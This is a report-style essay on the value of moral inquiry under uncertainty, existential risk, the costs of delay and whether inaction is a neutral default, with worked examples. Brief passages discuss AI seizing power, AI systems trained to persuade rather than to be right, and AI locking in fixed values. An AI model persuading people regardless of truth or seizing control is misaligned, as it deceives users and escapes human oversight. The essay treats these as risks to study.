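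The break-even point lies between the last two rows. If hens count, the campaigns are worth 38 times as much as the bed nets, so she should switch when her credence that they count is above 1/38, or about 2.6 per cent. If the review has reliability r and favours the hens, her credence becomes

0.01r / (0.01r + 0.99(1 − r))

This equals 1/38 when r = 99/136, or about 73 per cent. The review is worth nothing for this decision below that reliability, and each percentage point above it adds about $136,000 in value.

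The more confident she is to begin with, the more reliable the review has to be. If her credence that hens count were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the break-even reliability would be about 96 per cent. At 2 per cent, it would be 57 per cent. Moral inquiry is therefore most useful to people who are already quite unsure.

The same method applies to the dispute about human survival. In Rozendal's example from the start of this report, the future is worth +0.5 × 10²⁴ on the total view and −0.4 × 10²⁴ on the asymmetric view. Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in the total view and 40 per cent in the asymmetric view, and treats the units as comparable. Survival then has an expected value of 0.14 × 10²⁴. If this person could learn for certain which view was right before choosing between survival and extinction, the answer would be worth 0.16 × 10²⁴, more than the expected value of survival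 itself. An imperfect answer would have to be more than 65 per cent reliable to be worth anything.

These calculations need a common scale for different moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues assume that a year of healthy human life is worth the same whether or not hens count. But someone who decides that hens matter more relative to humans could conclude either that hens are worth more than they thought or that humans are worth less. If a year of human life were worth only a hundredth as much on the view that hens count, learning the answer for certain would be worth about $37,000 instead of $3.7 million. Harris (2021) argues in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* that we can compare value across theories only in some cases. In the others, a moral answer may have no definite value.

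Studying ethics also takes time. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is choosing between a career that would save a hundred strangers and one that would greatly improve the lives of 22 relatives. She is 95 per cent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times more. On these numbers, she should be willing to spend up to about sixteen years of a forty-year career studying if that would tell her for certain whether she is right. If she could learn nearly as much in two years, she should stop then. The example assumes that both careers remain open while she studies.

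### Is moral philosophy reliable enough?

Moral philosophers can't use a track record to show that they are more than 73 per cent reliable, as weather forecasters can, because nobody ever observes whether hens matter morally.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people instead look at their experience and ask how often research has changed their minds about a moral question, and how much their choices improved as a result. Many people used to think that giving a large share of their income to effective charities was optional, but decided after reading philosophical arguments that it was an obligation. If such changes are justified, moral study can be very valuable.

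Christian Tarsney objected that these changes might only show that people are overconfident and change their views too much when they meet a new argument. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should, as do self-interest and the wish to conform. They add that studying moral philosophy exposes people to a wider range of arguments.

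This reply gives some reason to think that study helps, but it does not show how much. How often people change their minds measures how persuasive an argument is, and false arguments can be both persuasive and influential. MacAskill and colleagues point out that Locke influenced the American constitution, Mill the campaign for women's suffrage, and Marx the rise of communism. These examples show that philosophy can change the world, but not that it usually improves it.

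A more direct approach is to compare philosophers' past views with what we now think about slavery, women's rights or the treatment of prisoners. If philosophers often reached our present views long before other people did, that would count in their favour. The comparison assumes that our present views are correct, though, and it would be selective if it included Mill's views on women but not Kant's.

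Agreement between people who have studied a question independently would be another kind of evidence. If two inquirers are each 73 per cent reliable and make unrelated mistakes, they will agree about 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If they agreed much less often, they could not both be as reliable as the foundation's leader needs. Agreement would not prove that they were reliable, since they might share prejudices.

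Philosophers do poorly on this test on the question of animals. In the 2020 survey, 48 per cent thought it ordinarily permissible to eat meat and 45 per cent thought it was not. If each of them had an independent 73 per cent chance of being right, about 73 per cent would have given the same answer. They might agree more on the narrower question of whether the welfare of hens counts at all. A majority can be more reliable than its members, but only if their errors are largely independent, whereas philosophers read the same books and learn from one another.

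The figure of 73 per cent for the reliability of moral philosophy is a guess, though none of this shows that the true figure is lower. Someone who plans to wait for moral answers has to make a similar guess about how good those answers will be.

MacAskill and colleagues nonetheless conclude that moral research should be one of the world's top priorities. They estimate that less than 0.05 per cent of the world's income is spent on working out what we ought to do, and past generations committed terrible wrongs partly because of mistaken moral views. This is a good argument for spending more on moral research, but not for pausing efforts to protect humanity until that research is finished.

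### Reflecting on one's own values

Moral inquiry can be useful without identifying the correct theory, because people can also work out what they care about in a particular choice, as the arborist and the baker did with their orange in the example by London and Mohseni.

Suppose a government values a programme to prevent extinction at 10. On reflection, it might notice that it could run the programme in two ways. One leaves people free to change course later, and the other gives a single body permanent control. It would value the first at 16 and the second at 4. If it did not notice the difference, it would be equally likely to end up with either, so 10 was a fair estimate. Once it sees the difference, it can choose the first and get 16.

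London and Mohseni call their main assumption the refinement reflection principle. If reflection divides an option into two versions with values u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of getting the first, then the option's present value must be

U₀ = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

where E means the average over everything that reflection might reveal. The rest of the proof is short. The larger of two numbers is always at least as great as any weighted average of them, and it is greater if the numbers differ. So if there is some chance that reflection will reveal a difference, a person can expect to do better by reflecting first.

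The principle is reasonable for someone who trusts their own reflection, because if they expect to think less of an option later, they should think less of it now. It is not reasonable for someone who expects reflection to corrupt them, such as an official who will spend the next year among people who profit from a project. The official can predict that this will make them like the project more, and should not treat their later opinion as an improvement.

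London and Mohseni also extend their theorem to the case where each round of reflection has a fixed cost and brings a smaller gain than the one before. The best rule is then to stop when the next round would gain less than it costs. If successive rounds gain 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and each costs 1, the government should reflect three times.

A deadline is different because the government could lose the whole opportunity. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of this during each round of reflection. The first round raises the programme's value from 10 to 16, or 14.4 after allowing for the risk. The second raises it from 16 to 19, or 17.1 after the same adjustment. The third would raise it from 19 to 20.5, but the adjusted value is 18.45, which is less than 19, so the government should stop after two rounds. If the risk were 40 per cent, it should not reflect at all, because 60 per cent of 16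 is less than 10. London and Mohseni do not analyse cases like this, and they leave uncertain costs to future work.

Another of London and Mohseni's results offers a way to make progress without settling the moral dispute. Suppose the total view values the government's programme at +10 and an asymmetric view values it at −2, with doing nothing worth zero on both. On reflection, the government might find that one version of the programme is worth +12 on the total view and +1 on the asymmetric view, while the other is worth +8 and −5. The first version is better than doing nothing on both views, so the government can choose it without deciding between them. London and Mohseni show that there is some chance of finding such an option as long as the decision-maker cannot rule it out in advance. The chance may be small, but looking for a version of a policy that both sides can accept may take much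 less time than getting them to agree on ethics.

### What is there to discover?

How far moral inquiry can reduce uncertainty also depends on what moral claims are about, which is the subject of metaethics. In the 2020 survey, 62 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. About 26 per cent favoured anti-realism.

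If moral realism is true, there is a correct answer to whether the total view is right, and later generations might find it. But they could also all agree on the wrong answer, since realism doesn't ensure that we have any way of discovering the correct one.

On some anti-realist views, what a person should aim at depends on what that person would value after careful reflection. People can still be mistaken about ethics and can learn more about it, but different people might reach different answers without any of them being mistaken. Someone who waited for later generations to work out what matters might therefore learn only what matters to those generations.

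Error theorists believe that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, and that none of them is true because there are no such facts. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) says that if they are right, moral reflection could still include studying how moral language works and judging moral practices by their social effects, such as whether they help people cooperate. That might be useful, but it would not tell anyone whether human extinction would be bad. If error theory is true, though, nobody makes a moral mistake by looking for an answer that does not exist, so the possibility that it is true is not much of a reason against moral research.

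Non-cognitivists, who made up 21 per cent of respondents, think that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, rather than beliefs about facts. Respondents had moved towards this view since 2009. MacAskill and colleagues argue that non-cognitivists have great difficulty explaining moral uncertainty, because it is unclear what it would mean to be 60 per cent confident in an attitude. If non-cognitivists are right, people could still make their attitudes better informed and more consistent, but two people who did so could continue to disagree.

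Waiting can resolve moral uncertainty only if different people, given time to think, would reach the same answer. About a quarter of philosophers lean towards anti-realist views, many of which give no assurance that they would.

### Could AI speed up ethics?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total research effort of AI systems would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched that of human researchers, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Their list of the past century's advances includes new theories of ethics and the field of population ethics. If AI speeds up moral philosophy in the same way, we might soon have work that would otherwise take until 2125.

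Ethics could be well suited to research by AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in fields that advance through pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and slowest where researchers need expensive experiments. Moral philosophers mostly work by reasoning. AI systems could search the literature for overlooked objections, test a theory against thousands of imagined cases and look for considerations nobody has thought of.

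People would still have to understand the results and decide whether to accept them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI would also bring forward moral decisions, such as what rights to give digital minds and how to divide up resources in space. If AI made both moral research and new technology ten times faster, the same amount of research would be finished before each decision as without AI, but people would have a tenth of the time to think about it.

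AI systems' work on moral questions would also be hard to check. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so people can rely on proofs they could never have found and may not fully understand. AI systems could produce proofs in population ethics too, including new impossibility theorems. But a computer check of the argument about populations A, B and C would confirm only that the conclusion follows from its premises, not whether we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion or give up the Mere Addition Principle.

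Developers can train AI systems to do better mathematics by rewarding proofs that pass a check for correctness. There is no similar check for a moral claim such as "the total view is correct". Developers could instead reward arguments that people find convincing, but this might produce systems that are good at persuading people whether or not their conclusions are true.

*Meta-ethics and AI* notes that even if people and AI systems came to agree on some moral claims, either side could still be badly mistaken. Agreement among several AI systems would add little evidence if they had learned from much the same text, since they would probably share the same errors.

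Moral answers are easier to check if the right answer for a person is whatever they would accept after careful reflection. An AI system could predict what a group of people would believe after a year of study, and researchers could then check the prediction. They would have to keep the system from influencing the group in the meantime. If moral facts are independent of what people would accept, even a perfect record of predictions would show only that the system understood people well.

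An AI system might need only an afternoon, at almost no cost, to review everything written about hen welfare. The foundation's leader would still need reason to believe its verdict was more than 73 per cent reliable before she let it change her choice.

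## Risks and lost chances during the wait

Answers about the long-term future, whether from philosophers or AI systems, are useful only if they arrive while we can still act on them.

### The chance that the choice survives

If the risk of losing the choice to a catastrophe or a lock-in is h each year, the chance of still having it after T years is

(1 − h)ᵀ

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 58 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for 300 years.

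MacAskill's model of 300 years of moral research, in *Normative Uncertainty*, leaves this risk out. In the model, waiting has an expected gain of 4 × 10¹³ lives and an expected cost of 2.4 × 10¹⁰. A 42 per cent chance of losing the choice removes about 1.7 × 10¹³ of the gain, some 700 times the cost of delay that MacAskill counts. The loss is smaller if the risk is lower:

| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 300 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years | Expected gain lost in 300 years |
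|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 58% | about 1 in 80 million | 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 37% | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.97% | 99% | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The middle row is close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of extinction risk. The last row is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Ord's total is a personal judgement, and he attributed much of it to AI and engineered pathogens. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) agrees about pathogens but treats AI as less of a concern. The dangers also change. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change was falling and that the risk of nuclear war had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine. Ord's total also leaves out some ways of losing the choice. MacAskill and Assadi's authoritarian world government would do too little harm to count as an existential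 catastrophe, but people could not undo it.

Even at a risk of one in six, waiting in MacAskill's model has an expected gain of about 2.3 × 10¹³ lives, far better than immediate extinction. But anyone who accepts the model's argument for holding off irreversible steps also has a strong reason to reduce risk now. Raising the chance of surviving the 300 years by one percentage point adds 4 × 10¹¹ expected lives, about 17 times the total loss from delay.

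The risk during the wait would have to fall below about 1 in 500,000 a year before it mattered less than the delay itself. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural risks alone total less than 1 in 870,000 a year. So humanity would have to remove nearly all the risks it creates for itself before it could ignore the danger of waiting.

### What delay costs when nothing goes wrong

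Even a safe wait involves a loss, because people who could have lived good lives in the meantime never exist. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates this loss for a civilisation that could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the region of space that contains our galaxy and about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

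Even so, Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could flourish for one billion, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the future's value, while adding one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth. Avoiding that much risk is therefore worth a delay of up to ten million years.

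On the same figures, humanity would lose 0.00003 per cent of the future by waiting 300 years in perfect safety. At Ord's level of risk, one in six per century, the expected loss from the same wait is about 42 per cent, over a million times as much. Over a long reflection of 10,000 years, humanity would lose a thousandth of 1 per cent of the future if it were safe throughout, but the expected loss would be almost total if the risk stayed at Ord's level. The length of a long reflection is a weak objection to it as long as humanity becomes safe first, as in Ord's plan.

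However, delay loses little value only on some moral views. Bostrom assumes in his calculation that future lives would be worth living and that creating more of them is better. On a person-affecting view, which is concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway, failing to create additional people is not a loss. But a delay might mean that people alive today die before they can benefit from new technology, so speed matters more on this view.

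Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this would mean for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could provide medicine that raised this to 1,400. If the only alternative were never to build it, building it at once would increase their life expectancy whenever

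(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. They would gain on average even if x were as high as 97 per cent. If a delay would make the technology safer, it is often better to wait, but usually for less than ten years.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out future generations, whose loss was the main reason for caution in *Astronomical Waste*. People who disagree about whether those generations count will disagree about how long to wait, even if they agree on every probability.

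Bostrom also cites a rule from a 2021 model by Binder for timing a dangerous step that people will take only once. Under the rule, they should wait as long as the yearly proportional increase in their chance of taking the step safely is greater than the yearly risk of a catastrophe from other causes. Suppose the chance of success is now 80 per cent and the other risks come to 0.18 per cent a year. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.15 percentage points. For existing people who also have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, the chance of success would have to rise by about 2 points.

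### Does the danger ever pass?

The loss of 1.7 × 10¹³ assumes that after the 300 years of research, humanity lasts for the rest of MacAskill's two million years. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, humanity would almost certainly not last that long. On average, it would complete only five more centuries. About 5 × 10¹⁰ people would live in those centuries, about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ of them during the research.

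For someone 80 per cent confident that new lives are bad, waiting would then have an expected value of

0.2 × (5 × 10¹⁰) − 0.8 × (2.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ −7 × 10⁹

This is worse than the zero for immediate extinction. Too few people would live after the research for its answer to make up for the lives added while waiting. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on the risk falling, not just on humanity surviving for 300 years.

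The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to use that power safely. On this view, if humanity survives the period, the risk will drop to a low level and stay there. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that without this assumption, a high present risk makes reducing that risk much less valuable than people suppose.

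Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's, in which each century has a value of v if humanity survives it and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20 per cent and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose we reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. This raises our chance of surviving the century by f × r. If we do survive, this century and everything after it are together worth v/r, so the gain is

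f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk makes the same proportional cut more likely to save us, but it also shortens the future we would save, and these two effects cancel out.

Reducing risk this century is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but the gain is smaller than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now and every century carries a 20 per cent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. With a risk of 0.2 per cent in every century, the same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000 times that value.

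A time of perils changes the result much more. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, on the assumption that it would otherwise stay at 20 per cent until the dangerous period ended. The values below are in centuries of human life:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
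| 200 years | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 1,000 years | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 2,000 years | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |

Reducing extinction risk is very valuable only if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk afterward is tiny. If the period is long, we will probably die out during it anyway.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a large drop in risk unconvincing. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord thinks natural risks are a very small part of the total, and engineered pathogens or hostile AI could probably reach a nearby colony. Greater wisdom might help, but Sagan and Ord say little about how it would reduce risk so much or so quickly. For example, a more united humanity might take better account of everyone's interests. But some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting the world would make survival at most twenty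 times as important to their governments. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period.

These doubts are a particular problem for people who want to leave moral questions to later generations. They expect those generations to be wiser, and may be relying on the same wisdom to reduce the risk. If those generations turn out no wiser, humanity will be less likely to survive and less able to judge whether it should.

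But we don't need to be confident in the time of perils to act on it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous period will last 200 years and that risk will then fall to 0.01 per cent per century. On Thorstad's figures, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is still worth about 16 centuries. Thorstad also accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today, however long humanity lasts.

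### Can slow progress prolong the danger?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect risk to fall. They also argue that slowing technological progress in general can make a catastrophe more likely, because humanity then spends longer at a dangerous stage of development.

Suppose technology has reached a stage at which the risk of catastrophe is 0.2 per cent a year, and humanity needs 200 years to get past it. The chance of surviving the stage is about 67 per cent. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 100 years and the chance would be about 82 per cent. If progress stopped, humanity would stay at this stage and a catastrophe would eventually be almost certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

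This assumes that more advanced technology will eventually be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that wealth could make it safer. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Risk could then rise while societies are fairly poor and fall once they are rich enough to pay for strict protection. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have described a similar pattern for pollution.

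In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Jumping ahead ten years in technological progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity avoids ten years of that risk.

The result is less clear when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, making the same inventions faster doesn't change the total risk. If doubling the speed of progress makes each year four times as dangerous, the total risk doubles, even though the period is half as long. If all the risk comes from new inventions, stopping progress entirely is safest. But some dangerous technologies already exist, and in a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with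 the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high.

In an earlier version of this argument, risk came from consumption. Thorstad criticised this because most people who think the risk is high are worried about technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed the model so that technology creates the risk, and believe it now avoids the criticism. Thorstad also objected that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it.

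A more serious doubt is whether rich societies would spend enough on safety. Each country pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it has a reason to leave the work to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth could increase total risk if policy is bad enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before people realise that growth is dangerous, the necessary precautions may never come.

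This is a reason not to halt all progress while humanity reflects, but it doesn't count against delaying a particular dangerous step. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, supporting vaccines while discouraging technology for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

### Chances that close without a catastrophe

Waiting can also lose a valuable opportunity, even if humanity remains safe. Suppose some governments could sign an agreement now that is worth 10, or study the subject for ten years and sign a better one worth 15. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one of them will withdraw for good, the chance that an agreement is still possible after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The expected value of waiting is then only about 9, so they should sign now unless they can find a way to prevent withdrawals.

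MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss opportunities of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They respond to the suggestion that we should concentrate on making superintelligence safe and leave our other problems to it. On this view, an unsafe superintelligence would take control and our other preparations wouldn't matter, while a safe one could solve the remaining problems better than we can.

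They accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, it will quickly overtake the work of people who search for drugs by hand today. Their work will mainly help patients who need treatment before then.

Other problems will arise before the AI that could solve them is developed. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. More advanced AI could not then restore the balance of power, because the group would control the more advanced AI too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before that of AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover is easier when AI helps people who already have some power.

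We can sometimes postpone the problem instead. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, or to do so only with widespread approval. People would then have time to consider, with the help of advanced AI, how to share space before anyone claimed it. Delaying settlement this way would require countries to negotiate the agreement early.

Early decisions can also set precedents. Governments are now working out rules for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027. The last significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so rules that countries adopt now could still be in force when space becomes far more valuable.

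Some preparations take a long time. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and faster AI would not necessarily make them agree much sooner. Officials need time to learn enough about a new technology to judge advice on it. Politicians and company directors often serve for years, so the people in office when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before anyone knew what decisions they would face.

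Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. Suppose one country has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and the winner would control everything. If a fifth of the world's resources would give this country half the benefit of having them all, a guaranteed fifth is worth 50 per cent of the full benefit to it, and the race is worth only 20 per cent. Its rival may also prefer a guaranteed four-fifths to an 80 per cent chance of everything. Both countries then have a reason to agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain by giving the other a share.

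Within a country, too, nearly everyone might support limits on personal power while they don't know who would benefit from removing them. But a group that expected to gain power would have a reason to oppose those limits.

Signing a deal to share power early is not enough if the winner can break its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard. Waiting might also make some agreements easier. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because the danger will be easier to see as AI becomes more capable. A deal to share power should therefore come before either country has a clear lead, while a ban might have to wait until both are frightened enough to accept it. If AI progress suddenly accelerated, one country could gain a decisive lead before the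 other recognised the danger, and the chance to make either agreement might be lost.

People who intend to leave a problem to later AI may still need to prepare in advance. Rules on purchasing or confidential data might prevent government officials from using the best systems, or officials might not trust advice they dislike. Changing the rules and collecting useful data early could bring the AI's help forward by a few months, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think could matter a great deal when technology is changing very quickly.

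They think most preparation for nanotechnology, and for technologies that can change people's preferences, can wait because both will probably arrive late in a period of rapid progress. They would still like a few people to develop expertise now, since these technologies could affect problems that arise earlier.

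## Is doing nothing a neutral default?

Someone who cannot tell whether humanity's future would be good, and does not expect to find out in time, might decide to do nothing because that seems neutral. The finance ministry that turned down the asteroid search, for example, could say it had no view on whether humanity should survive.

Rozendal argues that doing nothing is not neutral. If the risk of extinction is significant and nobody reduces it, extinction will eventually happen. Someone who thinks extinction would be good should therefore be content with inaction, while someone who thinks it would be a tragedy should be horrified by it. On this argument, we have to weigh doing nothing like any other option.

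In Rozendal's earlier example, the future was worth +0.5 × 10²⁴ on the total view and −0.4 × 10²⁴ on the asymmetric view. If a programme would lower extinction risk by one percentage point, turning it down loses 5 × 10²¹ on the total view and gains 4 × 10²¹ on the asymmetric view. If the units are comparable, the loss and gain cancel out only for someone with exactly 4/9 credence (about 44 per cent) in the total view. For anyone else, doing nothing is better or worse than the programme, ignoring the programme's cost.

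It is also unclear what doing nothing means. A rule of doing nothing would lead governments to opposite policies if one already pays for an asteroid search and another doesn't, because the first would continue its search and the second would not start one.

People who defend inaction as a default can reply that consequences are not all that matters. They can cite the moral difference between causing harm and allowing it, the dangers of intervening in things we do not understand, or the need for consent.

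### Doing harm and allowing harm

Many people believe the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing. In a case devised by Philippa Foot, you are driving to rescue five people from the incoming tide, and you can only reach them in time by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must stop, even though the five will drown.

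If the doctrine of doing and allowing is right, a government that fails to prevent extinction has only allowed it, which is easier to excuse than causing it but can still be very wrong. The doctrine matters most when preventing one harm means doing another, and searching for asteroids doesn't require harming anyone. Even when prevention does involve harm, the benefit can be large enough to justify it. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example that it is permissible to kill one person to save billions, though not to save three. The doctrine also doesn't excuse governments for dangers they create themselves, for instance by building nuclear weapons.

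The distinction between causing harm and allowing it has more force for someone who fears that the future will contain terrible suffering. If we prevent extinction, we help cause that suffering, whereas if an asteroid ends humanity, we have only allowed the extinction. But this reasoning also applies to almost everything else we do.

### The paralysis argument

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show that a strict ban on causing harm would forbid nearly all action. When you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other drivers, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That child will affect other people, including which children they have. Some of the people who exist because of your trip will cause fatal accidents and others will prevent deaths,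 so over the centuries your trip might cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

Suppose the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and that a death you cause counts twice as much as one you prevent or allow. The trip's score is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If you stay home, you can expect about as many deaths and rescues to follow, but you only allow them, so the score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The benefit of having milk is too small to make up the difference.

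MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that we should sit at home, and that people who accept the usual constraints on doing harm must therefore give something up. It seems wrong to sell weapons to a brutal dictator, even one who would otherwise buy them from someone else, which counts against the reply that we are not responsible for what other people freely choose to do. Ignoring effects below some level of probability may not avoid the conclusion either, because a risk that is small enough to ignore when it threatens one person may not be when it threatens a million.

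Staying still may not always count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have done more than let them die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual, but they are not completely confident that their argument favours immobility. This doubt doesn't help people who regard inaction as safe, because it means staying still can also be a way of doing harm.

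Their preferred solution is to act to improve the long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. The expected benefits of such actions are also long-term, so they could be large enough to outweigh the unpredictable harms. However, this would justify only a life devoted to the long-term future, and most people think morality demands far less. It also assumes that we can tell which actions would improve that future, which someone who is unsure whether survival is good may doubt.

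The finance ministry can't use the doctrine to defend its decision either way. If it doesn't fund the asteroid search, it will spend the money on something else, such as roads, and new roads change who is born just as surely as the search does. So if unpredictable harms are enough to rule out the search, the ministry can't build the roads either.

### Would less prevention be better?

A more practical defence of inaction is that confident reformers often make things worse. We have at least survived under present arrangements, and we don't know what would happen if we changed them.

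Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, discuss a similar worry about raising human intelligence, where we can neither predict the long-term consequences nor be sure how to value them. They suspect that many objections to raising it come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. In a study they describe, Californian electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with a reliable supply, 60 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and only 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58 per cent preferred to keep their unreliable service, and 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

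Their test for this bias is to consider the opposite change. If someone thinks that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad, they should explain why its present level is best. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year on preventing pandemics and refuses to spend $20 million, because nobody knows whether human survival is good. To apply the test, we consider whether it would be better to spend $5 million. Uncertainty about whether survival is good is no more a reason to keep spending at $10 million than to raise or lower it.

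The government might have a good reason not to change course. A change can be expensive, or its likely harm might outweigh its likely benefit. But Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, because a change can also turn out better than anyone expected.

To deal with the cost of change, they imagine a poison in the water supply that would make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. When the poison later disappears, nobody would add more poison to stop intelligence from rising above its old level. We can apply the same test to extinction risk. Suppose a new virus raises the risk, and a network of monitoring stations brings it back to its old level. If the virus died out, would we close the stations to stop the risk from falling below that level? If not, we should have wanted the stations even without the virus, provided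 they were worth the money.

The test doesn't work against someone who believes that survival would be bad, because they can favour less prevention without contradicting themselves. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed a reply available to defenders of the status quo. Bostrom and Ord themselves say the test is less decisive for very large changes.

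It is also hard to apply to changes that nobody can undo. A government can adjust its pandemic budget every year, but it could not reverse a permanent world government. Fear of unintended consequences is a good reason to avoid such a step, but a much weaker reason to neglect the risk of extinction, which is just as permanent.

### Does everyone have to agree?

A further objection is that nobody has the right to change humanity's future without the consent of the people affected. This counts strongly against imposing a world government on people who don't want one. But future people cannot consent to anything, including our decision to leave a risk alone. Requiring the consent of everyone an action might affect would also rule out ordinary activities such as driving to the supermarket.

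MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that an act is justified just because everyone could expect to benefit from it. They discuss a case by Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian if stopping would cost more lives among the patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance would make them all safer on average. MacAskill and Mogensen still think buying it would be wrong.

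If this view is right, a government can't justify a harmful way of preventing extinction just by showing that it would improve everyone's chances. It would need a better justification, and perhaps people's actual agreement. But any need for agreement applies to risks as well as remedies, and most people who live with the danger of nuclear war or engineered pathogens never agreed to it.

### How much evidence should governments require?

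Governments also make inaction the default when they demand strong evidence of a danger before regulating it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of a summit of governments in 2023, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait, society may be unprepared for a sudden advance in AI, and it may be too late to prevent the harm.

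*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why the evidence is slow to arrive. Tests done before an AI model's release do not reliably predict how it will behave in use, and companies keep much of what they know private. Even good evidence may not lead to action, because cautious companies can lose customers to less cautious ones, and major laws usually take years to pass.

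They also give an example of how early rules can go wrong. Some rules apply only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, so these rules may miss some of the models they were meant to cover.

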